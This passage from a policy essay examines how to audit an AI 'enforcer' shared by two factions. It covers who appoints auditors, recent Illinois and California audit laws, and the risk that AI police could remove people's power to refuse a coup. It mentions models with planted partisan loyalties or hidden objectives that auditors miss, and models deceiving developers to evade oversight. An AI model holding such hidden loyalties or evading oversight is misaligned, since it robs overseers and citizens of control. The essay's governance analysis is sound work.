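These cases don't prove that audits fail to increase trust, because nobody knows how many more people would have doubted the result without the audits. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of a losing candidate's supporters about an audit and compare their trust with that of the other half. The cases are still discouraging for Blue and Green, because counting paper ballots is far easier to understand than examining a neural network, and even a count run by the loser's own allies did not end the dispute.

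However, an audit may not need to persuade most losing voters. Georgia's officials certified the result, and Biden took office. An audit can still do a lot of good if it persuades the judges, civil servants and police officers whose help a losing faction would need to overturn a result.

### Who appoints the auditors

Citizens who can't judge an audit can at least ask who chose the auditor. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that American government agencies have good reason to look for models that favour a foreign state or an AI company, but no good reason to look for models loyal to the executive branch itself.

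The executive can also put pressure on AI companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip exports and can bring competition cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company might bias its model without being asked, in the hope of faster approval or a better contract. They want Congress to set up an independent technical team that would test the models government offices use and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, they say, outside researchers should test the commercial versions.

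The point about incentives is convincing, and it applies to Blue and Green. If Blue is in office, its agencies might be excellent at finding a loyalty to Green but not want to find one to Blue. But a legislature isn't necessarily independent, since Blue may control that too. It would be safer to let the faction out of office appoint the lead auditor. In Britain's parliament, similarly, a member of the opposition chairs the committee that examines public spending.

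The essay also suggests that a company with independently tested models could credibly say that auditors would detect any hidden objective. That is too optimistic, because auditors have missed many planted behaviours in experiments.

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is one of three recent American measures that give outside auditors a formal role. It applies mainly to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must hire independent auditors every year, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The public will receive redacted summaries, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that the attorney general and the state's emergency agency will receive the full reports.

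California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), AB 1405 requires AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials. Neither law requires companies to be audited.

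On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

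| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to be audited | The largest developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | The six signatories, by voluntary commitment |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The company that wants an audit | Each signatory |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the developer's safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work |

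All three leave the choice of auditor to the company. California's conflict-of-interest rules help, but a company can still look for a registered auditor with a lenient reputation. SB 813 may encourage this, because courts can consider an audit relevant when someone sues the company over harm. DigiNotar also had an independent audit every year.

The measures also serve a different purpose from a neutrality audit. Illinois' framework concerns catastrophic risk, so a company could comply with it fully while its model favoured one political party. The law requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight, but that requirement wouldn't cover a partisan loyalty the developer had installed itself, because the model wouldn't be deceiving the developer.

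A representative of the industry group TechNet raised another objection to SB 315, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This objection would apply even more strongly to an audit for neutrality, unless the factions had first agreed on what the auditors should count as bias.

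Stricter rules may follow. On 18 September, California's governor ordered officials to recommend by mid-November whether auditors with state credentials should work on site at leading AI companies. According to Mondaq, the recommendations will also cover a "kill switch" verified by the government.

### After a failed check

Germany's 2005 election stood even though its use of voting computers failed the constitutional standard. *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), the court's press release, explains that nothing indicated that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone could have manipulated them, so protecting the elected parliament took priority. One of the citizens had argued that he couldn't show manipulation because the machines had removed the means of showing it. The judgment came more than three years after the vote.

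That was a sensible way to avoid disrupting a country over a suspicion, but a similar rule would help a dishonest enforcer. Blue could stay in office because Green had no proof of cheating, even though the enforcer's design prevented Green from getting any. The factions could instead agree to send a disputed ruling to a human court whenever a check is incomplete. If an incomplete check cancelled the ruling outright, Green could obstruct an audit whenever it wanted to escape a defeat.

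Someone must also be able to carry out the court's decision. In the arrangement Blue and Green have chosen, people still operate the treasury and the police. If auditors discovered a week before an election that the enforcer was loyal to Blue, technicians could disconnect it and police officers could refuse unlawful orders, even if Blue objected.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people's refusal to join a coup now helps to protect democracy, and that AI could replace many of those people. An enforcer with its own machines would remove that protection. Shulman suggests building a similar refusal into military and police AIs, with very fast judicial review when they break the rules. He also points to Latin American crises in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was sometimes divided, and the army ended up choosing between them. If police machines followed a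 disloyal enforcer's rulings on which side was lawful, the enforcer would make that choice.

Citizens would also lose their influence in the coordination game. Strikes and tax refusal put pressure on a government because it needs workers and money. If machines did most of the work and the policing, the government could ignore such refusal, even if everyone joined in and the violation were common knowledge.

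Blue and Green could make the enforcer's authority expire every year unless both factions renewed it, with emergency decrees going to a human court in the meantime. Green could then remove an enforcer it no longer trusted by refusing to renew. But Blue could refuse too, perhaps because it had become strong enough to intimidate the court, and the commitment problem would return. Making the enforcer easy to remove weakens the guarantee against a faction that wants to break the agreement, but citizens who can't remove it have no remedy if the checks were wrong.

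When a system's checks are as unreliable as today's, the first danger seems easier to accept. The factions would need to give the human court some real decrees every year to keep it in practice. German towns could stop using their voting computers fairly easily, partly because most of the country had never stopped counting paper ballots.
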